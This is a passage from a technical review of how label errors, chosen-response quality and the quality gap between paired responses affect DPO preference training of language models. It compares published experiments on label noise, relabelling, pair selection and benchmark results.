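| Weak generators, 10,000 pairs | 57.5 | 60.5 | 46.2 |
| All generators, 60,908 pairs | 61.0 | 69.3 | 52.8 |

The strong generators gave the lowest average of the three groups, and the averages differ by only 0.8 points. Ivison and colleagues infer that GPT-4's decisions about which response to prefer matter more than the strength of the models that wrote the responses.

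The experiment doesn't show that correct labels matter more than good responses, because GPT-4 labelled all three subsets in the same way and the experiment therefore didn't test worse labels. The results do suggest that the strength of the generators mattered little here, but that could be because labels, the quality gap, the prompts or the number of pairs matters more.

The finding about generators is rather weak. Training on 10,000 pairs raised the average by 0.5 to 1.3 points, compared with 4.2 for the full dataset, so the groups had little room to differ. Another subset, with only 2,339 pairs, reached 57.8, higher than the result for 10,000 pairs from the strong generators.

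The quality gap probably differed between the groups too. The four strong models' average scores lie within 0.4 points of one another, while the weak models' averages span about a point. The weak group may therefore have offered more contrast, which in Geng and colleagues' view would make up for its poorer chosen responses. On instruction following, which includes AlpacaEval, the strong generators did beat the weak ones by 1.4 points. This fits Pan and colleagues' finding that the quality of chosen responses matters most when a judge compares open-ended answers, although the middle group did better than both.

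The 0.7-point gain that Ivison and colleagues got from aspect scores is also no larger than the 0.8-point gap between the groups of generators, which they describe as little difference. Their data don't establish whether label accuracy or response quality matters more.

### Changing only the labels

Testing the claim properly requires changing the labels while keeping the responses the same. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) did this in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, using a 770-million-parameter T5 model. The two tasks were summarising Reddit posts (the TL;DR dataset) and giving helpful replies in conversations from Anthropic's data. After SFT, the model wrote eight responses to each prompt, which the team randomly split into four pairs.

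An 11-billion-parameter reward model defined which response in each pair was better. The team then introduced errors in three ways:

- **Random noise:** they swapped a fixed share of the labels, whatever the responses.
- **Stochastic noise:** they drew each label at random using the Bradley–Terry formula, so pairs with close scores were more likely to get a wrong label.
- **Gaussian noise:** they added a random error to each response's score before comparing the two, as an imperfect reward model would.

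They trained with DPO at noise rates up to 50% and measured how often the 11B model rated the trained model's responses above the SFT model's. Below 30% noise, adding 10 points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped at 45% noise, where the win rate stayed above 50%, but at 50% noise it made the model worse than the SFT model.

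Some of this shape follows from how DPO works. Right and wrong labels push equally hard in opposite directions at the start of training, so with random errors at a noise rate $\eta$, the share of the original signal that remains is

$$(1 - \eta) - \eta = 1 - 2\eta$$

The remaining signal is 80% at a noise rate of 10%, 60% at 20%, 40% at 30%, 20% at 40% and zero at 50%. Each additional ten percentage points of noise removes the same amount of signal, but a growing share of what is left. Going from 10% to 20% noise removes a quarter of the remaining signal, and going from 30% to 40% removes half.

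The three kinds of noise did about the same harm when they mislabeled the same share of pairs. This is a little surprising, because stochastic and Gaussian noise mostly affect close pairs, where a mistake should matter less. But errors on close pairs alone can't add up to a high noise rate, so some clear comparisons must have had wrong labels too.

Gao and colleagues tried to limit the damage with a stronger penalty for moving away from the SFT model and with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. Neither helped in general. Removing pairs whose responses got similar scores from the 11B model worked better for some kinds of noise. With stochastic or Gaussian noise, this filter lowered the noise rate, and the trained model improved even when more than half of the data was removed. With random noise, the filter didn't change the noise rate, and the model didn't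 improve.

This is better evidence for the importance of labels than the noise curves alone. The filter uses only the 11B model's scores, so it keeps the same pairs under all three kinds of noise. The amount of data and the gap between the two responses' scores are therefore the same, and the difference in outcome should come from the labels. Removing close pairs did not help by itself. But a developer couldn't copy this filter exactly, because it relies on the model that defines the right answers.

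Gao and colleagues collected published estimates of the noise rate in labels from people, language models and reward models, and most lie between 20% and 40%. Many datasets may therefore be close to the point on these curves where further errors start to do substantial harm to the trained model.

### Random flips on larger models

More recent experiments use larger models and independent judges. In *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen-3-1.7B on part of HH-RLHF and on TL;DR, with 0%, 20% or 40% of the labels flipped at random. GPT-5 compared the trained models' responses with those of the SFT models they started from. The table shows the win rates for plain DPO.

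| Model and data | No added flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, HH-RLHF | 85.4 | 80.4 | 69.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, TL;DR | 72.2 | 64.6 | 56.1 |
| Qwen-3-1.7B, HH-RLHF | 75.4 | 68.2 | 58.2 |
| Qwen-3-1.7B, TL;DR | 73.9 | 65.4 | 54.5 |

Flipping the first 20% of labels lowered scores by 5 to 9 points, and flipping the next 20% lowered them by another 8 to 11. All four models still scored higher than they did at the start, even with 40% of the labels flipped.

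The data already contained errors before these flips. Suppose a quarter of the original labels are wrong. Flipping 20% of all labels at random then corrects some mistakes but creates more new ones, raising the noise rate from 25% to 35%. Flipping 40% raises it to 45%. On this assumption, each ten-point increase in actual noise lowers the win rate by roughly 5 to 11 points even at high noise rates, much less than in Gao and colleagues' experiment. One likely reason is that they used the same reward model to define the correct labels and to judge the results, so any failure to learn that model's preferences counted fully against the trained model. GPT-5 had no part in labelling Wang and colleagues' data and may judge responses by different criteria.

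Wang and colleagues also worked out what plain DPO would learn from random flips in the ideal case. If one response is truly better and its label is wrong with probability $\eta$, the loss is lowest when

$$\sigma(m) = 1 - \eta, \qquad \text{so} \qquad m = \log \frac{1-\eta}{\eta}$$

The margin is 1.39 at a noise rate of 20% and 0.41 at 40%. It shrinks as the noise rate rises but stays positive below 50%, so the model still ranks the better response higher. In a toy experiment with a single pair and randomly drawn labels, the trained preference settled close to the predicted 80% and 60%.

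In a real dataset, each pair has one fixed label, so labelling errors don't average out in this way. The model has to rely on similar pairs with correct labels, and may memorise the mistakes instead. Plain DPO makes this more likely because it gives the most weight to pairs that the model ranks against their labels. With 40% of the labels in HH-RLHF flipped, Wang and colleagues' loss, which gives such pairs little weight, raised Llama's win rate from 69.8 to 85.6. Much of the damage therefore seems to come from DPO's weighting rather than from a lack of information in the data.

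A stricter comparison is against a model trained on unflipped labels. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that plain DPO's win rate against such a model was 45.9% with 10% of the labels flipped and 34.5% with 30% flipped. Equal models would score 50%, so the win rate falls slowly at first and then quickly, as in Gao and colleagues' curves.

In *Learning Where It Matters*, Cho, Kim and Kim (2026) trained Mistral-7B-Instruct on UltraFeedback with SimPO instead of DPO. The model's score on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 rose from 17.1 to 32.1 with the original labels, but only to 25.1 with 20% of them flipped, so the flips removed nearly half of the gain. Three runs with the original labels scored between 30.4 and 33.0, a much smaller variation than the difference the flips made.

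Label errors that follow a pattern can be worse than random ones. Cho and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B with DPO on HH-RLHF and measured how often it ranked held-out pairs correctly. Accuracy fell from 63.3% to 57.0% when they flipped 40% of the labels at random, and to 51.7%, close to chance, when they flipped only 10% in a way that favoured shorter responses.

This limits Gao and colleagues' conclusion that the rate of noise matters and the type does not. None of their three kinds of noise favoured a particular feature such as length, so the errors gave the model no consistent pattern to learn. Cho and colleagues' results are uneven, however, with slightly higher accuracy when 20% of labels had these length-based flips than when 10% did. Tang and colleagues also found that ranking pairs correctly is not the same as writing good responses.

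### Correcting labels instead of corrupting them

Flipping labels in a dataset shows how adding errors affects the trained model. Developers would rather know how much they can gain by removing the errors already in their data, which is harder to test. *Clean First, Align Later* (2025), a benchmark of methods for cleaning preference data, notes that there is no ground truth for whether a preference label is correct. It therefore judges each method by how well a model trained on the cleaned data performs.

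In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) compared different labels for the same responses. They trained a reward model on the original human labels, then reversed every label it disagreed with, about 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20% in TL;DR. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge, Qwen2.5-3B trained with DPO on the corrected HH-RLHF labels had a win rate of 55.7% against its SFT version, compared with 51.0% for the original labels. On TL;DR, the win rate rose only from 59.4% to 60.2%.

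Xu and colleagues then treated the corrected labels as the truth and tested a way to approximate them with less human labeling. GPT-4o labels all the pairs, a reward model trained on those labels identifies the ones most likely to be wrong, and people relabel some of these. After several rounds, the latest reward model relabels the whole dataset. The method required human labels for only 6 to 7% of the pairs, though in the experiment the corrected labels stood in for people's answers.

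| Labels used for DPO | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49.2 | 59.2 |
| GPT-4o, with a random 6–7% from people | 52.5 | 59.8 |
| Xu and colleagues' method | 58.1 | 62.3 |
| All labels from people, after correction | 55.7 | 60.2 |

On HH-RLHF, changing only the labels made a difference of 8.9 points. Training on GPT-4o's labels produced a model no better than the SFT model, while training on labels from Xu and colleagues' method produced a clearly better one. This is probably the best evidence that a developer can gain a lot by relabelling existing responses.

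The smaller differences are less reliable. A reward model trained on GPT-4o's labels agreed with the corrected labels on 74.7% of the HH-RLHF test pairs, so perhaps a quarter of GPT-4o's labels were wrong. Replacing a random 6% of them would then have corrected only about 1.5% of the dataset, yet the win rate rose by 3.3 points. Such a large effect from so few corrections seems unlikely, so some of the rise is probably chance. The 0.8-point gain from correcting TL;DR could easily be chance too.

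Xu and colleagues' method did better than the labels it was trying to reproduce, even though its final reward models agreed with those labels on about 90% of test pairs. By this standard, the method's labels must have contained errors. Xu and colleagues think the human labels still contained noise and bias, which their method partly filtered out. Alternatively, labels from a single reward model may be more consistent, and therefore easier to learn from, even where a person would disagree with them. The original correction is ambiguous in the same way, because a reward model decided which human labels to reverse.

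The corrections also helped less than the flip experiments might suggest. Reversing a fifth or a quarter of the labels raised the win rate by 0.8 and 4.7 points, whereas 20% random flips lowered it by 5 to 9 points in Wang and colleagues' experiments. Perhaps many of the reversed labels were for responses of similar quality, where either label was defensible, while random flips also affect pairs in which one response is obviously better.

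### Wrong labels and worse chosen responses

A supporter of the chosen-quality view can accept all these results, because wrong labels also lower chosen quality. If the better response in a pair scores $d$ points higher on average, randomly flipping a fraction $\eta$ of the labels lowers the average chosen quality by $\eta d$ and shrinks the average gap between chosen and rejected responses to $(1-2\eta)d$.

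Flipping labels lowers the average quality of the chosen responses, but that may not explain all the damage. If only average chosen quality mattered, a rough estimate from Pan and colleagues' tier results is that flipping a fifth of the labels on the best-and-worst pairs would lower the AlpacaEval score by about 3.7 points, or a sixth of the gain from training. Cho and colleagues' model lost nearly half of its gain with the same share of flips. The two studies used different models, responses and training methods, so the comparison is only suggestive. Wrong labels plausibly do more harm than the average implies, because a flipped pair cancels some of what the model learned from the others, while a correctly labelled pair with a mediocre chosen response still pushes the model in the right direction.

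Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024) compared bad text and bad labels more directly in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*. They trained GPT-2-large to write positive film reviews and scored the results with a sentiment classifier. When low-quality text had weakened the model during SFT, lowering $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.01 let DPO make up some of the loss. When 40% of the preference labels were wrong, a lower $\beta$ did not restore the performance achieved with clean labels. Wu and colleagues conclude that DPO is robust to low-quality data but not to wrong labels. However, they put low-quality text only in the SFT data, so the result suggests that DPO can recover from a poor starting model. It does not show whether DPO can learn well from pairs of poor responses.

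## Chosen quality or quality gap: why two studies of the same model disagree

Two of the studies disagree about whether DPO can learn well from pairs of mediocre responses, although both trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT. Pan and colleagues found that the model improved mainly when the chosen responses got better. Geng and colleagues found that the model learned as much from a 3-billion-parameter model's responses as from much better ones, provided the rejected responses were clearly worse. The two teams designed their experiments very differently.

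| | Pan and colleagues | Geng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the responses | a ranked pool of five per prompt, from many generators | one model for all chosen responses, a smaller one for all rejected |
| Basis of the label | reward-model score | model size |
| Measure of quality | reward-model score of every response | GPT-4o scores from 1 to 5 for 10,000 responses per generator |
| Pairs from the main prompt set | 41,633, used twice | 100,000 to 264,806, used once |
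| Training settings | the same for every dataset | tuned for each dataset |
| Repeated runs | average of three | best of five for the top setup |
| Main result | AlpacaEval 2 | average of 11 benchmarks |

The number of pairs probably explains little of the disagreement. Both teams used batches of 32 pairs, so Pan and colleagues' models went through about 2,600 updates, and the models in Geng and colleagues' comparison of 21 Qwen pairings went through about 3,100.

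How each team built its pairs probably matters more, because it changes what "a larger gap" means. Pan and colleagues labelled each pair by its scores, so the chosen response always had the higher one. Geng and colleagues always chose the larger model's response, even when it was worse. Suppose the quality difference between paired responses varies from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of 1. With an average gap of 0.2, the larger model's response is worse in 42% of pairs. That share falls to 31% with a gap of 0.5, 16% with a gap of 1 and 2% with a gap of 2. Widening the gap between two generators therefore also removes wrong labels, quickly at first and then hardly at all. Some of the benefit that Geng and colleagues attribute to the gap may come from better labels, which could also help explain why their curve levels off at a gap of about 0.55.

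Nobody can convert that 0.55 on GPT-4o's scale into points on the reward model's scale. The smallest average gap in Pan and colleagues' UltraFeedback experiments was 1.3 reward-model points. If that gap was already past the point where Geng and colleagues' curve levels off, the two teams' findings about the gap agree.

Training settings could also have hidden some effects. *ξ-DPO* (2026) describes a variant of DPO that gives less weight to pairs the model already separates by more than a set margin. Setting the margin too high on data with small gaps sharply lowered performance and made the model repeat itself, while setting it too low on data with large gaps weakened performance. Pan and colleagues used the same learning rate and $\beta$ for datasets with very different gaps, and those settings may have suited some datasets better than others.

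Pan and colleagues' $\beta$ of 0.1 was also effectively much larger than the one Geng and colleagues used. Geng and colleagues set $\beta$ to 5 or 10, but they divided each response's log-probability by its length in tokens. For responses of 700 tokens, about the average for the chosen responses in their best dataset, this is like a $\beta$ of 0.007 to 0.014 in the ordinary loss. In Pan and colleagues' formula for the best DPO model, a smaller $\beta$ amplifies any contrast between chosen and rejected responses.

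### One chat benchmark against an average of eleven

In Pan and colleagues' study, improving the chosen responses from the low tier to the best raised the model's AlpacaEval score by 10.7 points. AlpacaEval 2 is one of the 11 benchmarks Geng and colleagues used, and a gain of that size on it alone would raise an 11-benchmark average by only about one point.

The results for the same models follow a different pattern on Pan and colleagues' other four benchmarks (GSM8K, MMLU, IFEval and TruthfulQA). The table shows the average score on those four for some of the models trained on UltraFeedback.

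| Chosen tier | Rejected tier | Mean gap | AlpacaEval 2 | Average of the other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Worst | 3.64 | 25.8 | 68.3 |
| High | Worst | 5.32 | 30.9 | 70.4 |
| Best | High | 2.29 | 33.6 | 69.1 |
| Best | Worst | 7.61 | 36.5 | 71.2 |

On AlpacaEval, improving the chosen response had almost four times the effect of worsening the rejected one. On the other four benchmarks, the first change added about 3 points and the second about 2. The middle two rows also switch order. Choosing the best response over a high-quality one did better on AlpacaEval, while choosing a high-quality response over the worst did better on the other four.

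The choice of benchmark doesn't fully explain the disagreement. In the datasets where Pan and colleagues kept the gap roughly constant, better responses raised the average of MMLU, IFEval and GSM8K by about 2 points. Widening the gap while keeping the same chosen responses raised it by only 0.2 or 0.3. On AlpacaEval, each extra point of chosen quality on the reward model's scale added 2.3 to 4.0 points in those datasets, while each extra point of gap added 0.3 to 0.9.

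The AlpacaEval scores are also a problem for Pan and colleagues. The highest score in their tier experiments, 36.5, came from training on the best response in each pool of five, but Geng and colleagues' model scored nearly as high, 36.1, with chosen responses from Qwen 2.5 3B.

In their tests, Pan and colleagues generated answers with beam search, which tracks several possible continuations at once, while Geng and colleagues used the evaluation code from Tülu 3. The starting model still scored similarly in both tests, at 12.7 and 12.2, so the gains were 23.8 and 23.9 points. Beam search could help a trained model more than an untrained one, and Geng and colleagues' tuning and choice of the best run probably raised their score. The 0.4-point difference between the final scores is meaningless, but their similarity suggests that a small model's responses can improve chat performance about as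 much as the best responses from a mixed pool.

A comparison in Geng and colleagues' own tests supports this. The original Tülu 3 data, whose chosen responses GPT-4o rated much higher, produced an AlpacaEval score of 32.8, so chosen quality can't be the only thing that matters for chat.

Neither chosen quality nor the quality gap explains why training on responses from two Qwen models improved Tülu more than training on responses from two Llama models. Llama 3.2 3B scores 18.7 on AlpacaEval 2 and the 1B version scores 8.8, while Qwen 2.5 3B scores 17.8 and the 1.5B version scores 7.2. By this measure, the two pairs have almost the same chosen quality and almost the same gap. Yet training on the Llama pair raised Tülu's score only to 24.9, 11.2 points below its score after training on the Qwen pair.

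### A two-outcome example

Pan and colleagues argue, partly from their formula, that the quality of the chosen responses limits what DPO can achieve. A simple example shows that the formula doesn't imply such a limit.

Suppose every answer is either good or bad. Let $p$ be the share of good answers the model gives before training and $q$ the share afterwards, and let $c$ and $r$ be the shares of good answers among the chosen and the rejected responses. The formula then becomes

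$$\frac{q}{1-q} = \frac{p}{1-p} \left( \frac{c/(1-c)}{r/(1-r)} \right)^{1/\beta}$$

With $\beta = 1$, training multiplies the model's odds of giving a good answer by the ratio of the odds that a chosen response is good to the odds that a rejected one is. If a model answers well 90% of the time, its odds are 9. If 60% of the chosen responses and 30% of the rejected ones are good, the ratio is 3.5. Training then raises the model's odds to 31.5, so it answers well 97% of the time. If the model had instead learned to imitate the chosen responses perfectly, it would answer well only 60% of the time.

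| Good among chosen | Good among rejected | Odds after training | Good answers after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 30% | 31.5 | 97% |
| 95% | 65% | 92 | 99% |
| 90% | 88% | 11 | 92% |
| 60% | 90% | 1.5 | 60% |

The third row shows that much better chosen responses help less than mediocre ones if the rejected responses paired with them are nearly as good. In the last row, the rejected responses come from the model itself and $\beta = 1$, which is the case Pan and colleagues use to illustrate their limit. The trained model then exactly matches the chosen responses, but here it learns from pairs in which the rejected response is usually the better one. By Pan and colleagues' own measure, their datasets never contain such pairs. If the chosen responses were good 95% of the time, the limit in this case would be 95%, but only because $\beta$ is 1. With $\beta = 0.1$, the model would give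 good answers more than 99.9% of the time.

Another of their results supports the same conclusion. They prove that a training step makes a response in the data more probable if that response beats its alternatives more often than the model currently predicts. At the start of training, DPO's implied prediction is that each response in a pair has a 50% chance of winning, so a mediocre response that usually appears next to worse ones becomes more probable.

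The example leaves out things that matter in practice. It assumes unlimited data, so the model can learn the true shares. In a real dataset, most responses appear only once, and the model may memorise particular pairs, or training may stop far from the formula's solution. The example also assumes that the model can recognise a good response. A real model has to infer from examples what the chosen responses have in common, and it can learn the wrong feature, as Geng and colleagues' model did when it turned almost every word into a heading.

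The last omission is coverage, where Pan and colleagues have a stronger case. If the best kind of answer never appears in the data, a large quality gap between the other answers doesn't make up for its absence. So the quality of the best chosen responses, rather than the average quality, can limit how good the trained model becomes.

### A reading that fits most of the results

The two studies' findings are compatible if chosen quality and the gap each matter only up to a point. Chosen quality would matter until the responses are about as good as the model's own, and the gap would matter until it is wide enough for the model to learn what makes one response better. This fits the smaller-than-expected gain that Geng and colleagues got with Qwen 1.5B's responses, and the small benefit that Pan and colleagues got from widening gaps that were already fairly large. Each team also accepts that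 the factor the other team emphasizes has to reach some minimum.

*Instruction Quality Matters* offers a possible reason why widening the quality gap stops helping. Once the model separates two responses by a wide margin, the weight DPO gives the pair falls close to zero. If the model learns obvious contrasts quickly, those pairs contribute little for the rest of training, while pairs with a better rejected response still contribute. However, the weight depends on what the model has learned, not directly on the judge's scores.

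Some results don't fit this reading. Better chosen responses seem to keep raising AlpacaEval scores even when they are well beyond the model's own level. In Pan and colleagues' experiments, going from high-tier to best-tier chosen responses added 5.6 points, even though the high tier, the second-best of five responses, was probably already better than what Tülu would write. *Olmo 3*'s newer generators also raised the AlpacaEval score without raising the average.

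The harmful Qwen datasets are a more serious problem. When the 72B model wrote the chosen responses and the 32B or 14B model wrote the rejected ones, the chosen responses were far better than Tülu's own. Too small a gap between chosen and rejected responses would explain why Tülu gained little, but not why it got worse.

The Llama and Qwen pairs don't fit well either. On the 11 benchmarks, the Llama generators are 16.8 points apart and the Qwen generators 11.7, and both chosen models score close to Tülu. Yet Tülu's average rose to 61.1 with the Llama pair and to 63.4 with the Qwen pair. Picking the best of five runs may account for some of this difference, but the wider gap brought no advantage, and two pairs of generators with similar scores can have different effects on the trained model.

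### Selecting pairs by the size of the gap

Other researchers have trained on only some of the pairs in an existing dataset. In *Clear Preferences Leave Traces*, Diwan, Ergen and colleagues (2025) selected pairs from UltraFeedback without using a judge. They divided each response's log-probability under the reference model by the response's length, and kept a pair if the two results differed by more than a threshold, regardless of which was higher. Pairs kept at higher thresholds also had larger gaps in GPT-4's scores.

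Diwan and colleagues tested the trained models on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers in short conversations out of 10. Llama-3-8B scored 7.40 after DPO on all the pairs and 7.80 after DPO on the 31% above the highest threshold. Llama-3.1-8B gained 0.14 from training on 57% of the pairs. Mistral-7B gained 0.17 with 70% of the pairs, but only 0.01 with 48% and 0.03 with 21%. They conclude that no single threshold suits every model, since a higher threshold selects clearer pairs but leaves fewer of them.

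These results suggest that many small-gap pairs are unnecessary, but they are weak evidence that the gap itself caused the gains. The comparison was with the full dataset, not with random subsets of the same size, and most of the differences are small. Pairs with larger gaps may also have better chosen responses.

In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) kept the amount of data constant. They split UltraFeedback into three groups by the gap in its original ratings, took 5,000 pairs from each and trained Llama-3-8B on each set with DPO. The AlpacaEval score fell as the gap shrank. About half of UltraFeedback's pairs have a gap below 1, so the result is relevant to much of the dataset. But the experiment didn't hold chosen quality constant.

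Their most relevant test for the disagreement used pairs with no quality gap. They picked 2,000 pairs in which both responses had the same high score and 2,000 in which both had the same low score, and ran DPO on each set. If chosen quality could help without a gap, the model trained on the high-scoring pairs should have done better.

| Model | Before training | High-scoring pairs | Low-scoring pairs |
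|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 3.7 | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 2.4 | 4.2 | 3.3 |

Pang and colleagues report a slight benefit from response quality, but only for Mistral. The standard errors in their main AlpacaEval results are mostly between 0.6 and 1.3, so neither difference between the two sets is reliable. The sets were also small. Still, the test covers the range Pan and colleagues left out, and its results show no sign that good responses help DPO much when the chosen and rejected responses are equally good.

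Good responses in small-gap pairs can still be useful for imitation. Pang and colleagues sorted the data from large gaps to small ones, trained with DPO on most of it, and then used SFT on the chosen responses from the 7,387 pairs with the smallest gaps. Llama scored 14.4 on AlpacaEval, versus 9.4 with ordinary DPO. When they raised the cut-off so that about half of the pairs went to SFT, the score fell to 3.8, about the same as before training. SFT on all the chosen responses lowered the score to 0.3.

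That result contrasts sharply with Pan and colleagues' experiment, where SFT on the best responses raised Tülu's score from 12.7 to 35.8. Their pool included newer responses than those in the original UltraFeedback. The models and judges also differed, but the chosen responses in one study can be much better examples to imitate than those in another.

### A pair's value depends on the model

A judge's scores also can't show how useful a pair is to a particular model. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, estimated this with an influence function. For a pair $d$ with DPO loss $\ell(d)$, it is approximately

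$$\text{influence}(d) \approx \nabla_\theta L_{\text{val}} \cdot \nabla_\theta \ell(d)$$

where $L_{\text{val}}$ is the average DPO loss on a separate set of validation pairs. If the two gradients point in similar directions, a training step on $d$ also lowers the validation loss. The gradients depend on the model's parameters, so the same pair can have a positive influence on one model and a negative influence on another.

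The team trained Qwen3-0.6B and Llama-3.2-1B on 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs, divided the pairs into thirds by influence, and continued training on each third. Training on the lowest third made the models worse at ranking 300 test pairs. Training on the highest third helped at first, but then the models overfitted and the test loss rose. Only the middle third gave steady improvement.

Calculating influence took almost ten hours for the 1B model, so Zhang and colleagues developed a faster substitute that took five minutes. It combines the DPO margin with the difference between a pair's loss under the current model and its loss under a model trained on the validation pairs. Training on the 50 to 64% of the data selected this way raised win rates by an average of 13.58 points over training on all of it, across several model families and two training methods.

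The detailed experiments on influence used very small models and measured how well they ranked pairs, not how well they write. Still, the win rates suggest that selecting data for a particular model is useful. Differences between models can't explain why Pan and colleagues disagree with Geng and colleagues, since both trained the same model. But a threshold such as 0.55 may apply only to Tülu-3-8B-SFT, and a stronger model may learn nothing new from a pair with a clear gap.

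### An experiment that would decide between them

To settle the disagreement, an experiment would need to vary chosen quality and the quality gap independently, each over a wide range. Researchers could collect a large pool of responses to each prompt and score them on the same scale as the starting model's own responses. They could then build 16 datasets by combining four levels of chosen quality, from well below the model's own level to well above it, with four gap sizes, the smallest close to zero. Every dataset would need the same prompts and the same mix of generators for both chosen and rejected responses. Researchers would check the labels with a scorer that wasn't used to select the responses, tune training equally for each dataset, and report AlpacaEval separately from the other benchmarks.

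If Pan and colleagues are right, better chosen responses should help at every gap wide enough to learn from, even when those responses are already better than the model's own. If Geng and colleagues are right, better chosen responses should stop helping once they reach about the model's own level, while widening the gap should keep helping up to a threshold. With three runs per dataset, the experiment would need 48 training runs. Geng and colleagues report that one run on 100,000 pairs takes four to six hours on a single server with H100 chips, so all 48 runs would take 8 to 12 days on that server, plus time for tuning.

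Even this experiment could not separate the effect of the gap from the effect of the rejected response's quality. Repeating the grid with a second starting model would help. If the rejected response matters because of how it compares with what the model already writes, the results should change with the quality of the model's own responses, but they should stay the same if only the contrast within the pair matters.

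## How much label error training can absorb

Randomly flipping labels clearly harms the trained model. But when researchers changed labels in less artificial ways, the resulting models often scored within about a point of one another, even in an experiment that marked wrong answers as chosen. Perhaps a good deal of label error does little harm in training, or perhaps these experiments couldn't have detected the harm.

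### Swapping the judge

Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (*Tülu 3*, 2024) had five language models judge the same responses to 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts, then trained a separate model with DPO on each judge's labels. The table shows each model's average over 12 benchmarks and its scores on two of them.

| Judge | Average | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57.3 | 60.4 | 20.6 |
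| Llama 3.1 405B | 57.2 | 59.0 | 21.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 57.0 | 59.9 | 20.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 56.9 | 60.1 | 21.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 56.6 | 58.2 | 18.6 |

Using the cheaper GPT-4o mini as the judge instead of GPT-4o lowered the average by only 0.4 points. As in UltraFeedback's pipeline, changing the judge can change which responses are paired as well as how they are labeled, so the 0.4-point drop covers both effects. But the comparison includes neither a poor judge nor the model's score before DPO, so it can't show how bad a judge would have to be to make the trained model worse.

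The team also tried checking the chosen responses with a program. They generated about 66,000 pairs from prompts with verifiable constraints and kept the roughly 26,000 whose chosen response met every constraint. In the other 60% or so, the chosen response broke at least one. Adding the filtered pairs to the training data raised the score on IFEval, which tests whether models follow such constraints, by only one point and slightly lowered the average score. The final recipe used an unfiltered version.

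This is weak evidence that label errors are harmless. A chosen response that breaks a constraint may still be better than a rejected one that breaks two, so the filter removed many pairs whose labels could have been right. The filter also discarded most of the data.

Another set of about 20,000 pairs improved IFEval scores more. The developers started with a response that met all the constraints in its prompt. GPT-4o then rewrote the prompt to relax one constraint, and the response to the new prompt, which broke the original constraint, became the rejected one. The two responses therefore differ on that constraint, and the label correctly identifies the one that meets it. The rejected responses in the filtered pairs may also have met their constraints, which would leave the model less to learn about them.

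### Relabelling and reversing pairs

Geng and colleagues used GPT-4o to relabel their best dataset, in which Qwen 2.5 3B wrote the chosen responses and the 1.5B version wrote the rejected ones. GPT-4o preferred the 3B response in 80.5% of pairs, so about a fifth of the labels changed. Training on GPT-4o's labels gave an average score of 62.9, compared with 63.4 for the original labels.

Some individual benchmarks differed more than the averages. GPT-4o's labels raised the TruthfulQA score from 57.7 to 62.4 and lowered the MATH score from 42.6 to 40.6. Geng and colleagues say the results were comparable except on AlpacaEval 2, where, judging by the averages, size-based labels did several points better.

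The size-based labels may also have been as accurate as GPT-4o's. If the two sources were equally accurate and made independent mistakes, each would have to be right about 89% of the time to agree on 80.5% of pairs. The experiment would then have replaced one set of labels with an equally noisy set. It supports using model size as a cheap substitute for a judge, but it doesn't show how much worse the trained model would be if a fifth of the labels were wrong.

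When the two responses differ in one clear feature, the label determines which way the model moves. In the experiment with section headings, preferring three headings over two made the model write many more, while reversing every label lowered its average from 5.9 headings to 1.1.

The effect was much smaller for general quality. In the experiment that paired Llama 8B's own responses with the 3B model's, reversing all the labels lowered the score by 1.1 points compared with correct labels. If the drop is proportional to the number of wrong labels, reversing a fifth of them would lower the score by about 0.2 points, which an experiment of this size couldn't detect.

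### Marking wrong answers as chosen

Lee and colleagues tested labels that contradict the right answer. They used Nemotron-4B to sample solutions to 3,500 mathematics problems and built four datasets, one for each combination of correct and incorrect final answers in the chosen and rejected solutions. They then trained Nemotron-8B on each dataset with DPO.

The model scored about 71.1% on mathematics before training and between 71.9% and 73.0% afterwards. Training worked best on pairs where the correct answer was chosen over an incorrect one, and worst on pairs of two incorrect answers. Training on pairs where the incorrect answer was chosen over a correct one still raised the score.

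On science and engineering questions, the model scored 57.3% and 57.1% after training on the two datasets whose rejected answers were incorrect, and 56.7% and 56.6% after training on the two whose rejected answers were correct. Lee and colleagues suggest that learning to avoid flawed reasoning may transfer better to new subjects than learning to imitate correct solutions.

They conclude that much of the learning signal lies in the quality of the reasoning, not in the final answer. Solutions with wrong answers can contain good reasoning, but this doesn't explain why the model improved whether it was trained to prefer the correct solutions or the incorrect ones. At the start of training, swapping the labels on a pair exactly reverses the DPO update. So if preferring correct solutions makes the model better, preferring incorrect ones should at first make it worse, whether the useful difference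 is in the answer or the reasoning.

Part of the gains probably came from something other than the contrast. Lee and colleagues kept the best-performing checkpoint (a saved version of the model) from each run. If training had no real effect and a run had five checkpoints whose scores varied around 71.1 with a standard deviation of 0.7, the best score would still average 71.9, equal to the lowest result in the experiment. Lee and colleagues also used a very low learning rate, $5 \times 10^{-8}$, so training may have changed the model too little for the labels to matter much.

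### Comparing the differences with chance

A model trained twice on the same data with different random seeds gets somewhat different scores. In their work on combining pairs of weak models, Sun and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with three seeds and merged the resulting weights by two methods. The table compares the variation between seeds with the effects of changing the labels.

| What changed | Largest difference in average score |
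|---|---|
| Judge, among Lambert and colleagues' five | 0.7 |
| Model size or GPT-4o as the source of labels | 0.5 |
| Right or reversed order, Llama 8B and 3B | 1.1 |
| Correctness of the chosen and rejected answers | 1.1 |
| Only the seed, first merging method | 0.9 |
| Only the seed, second merging method | 1.7 |

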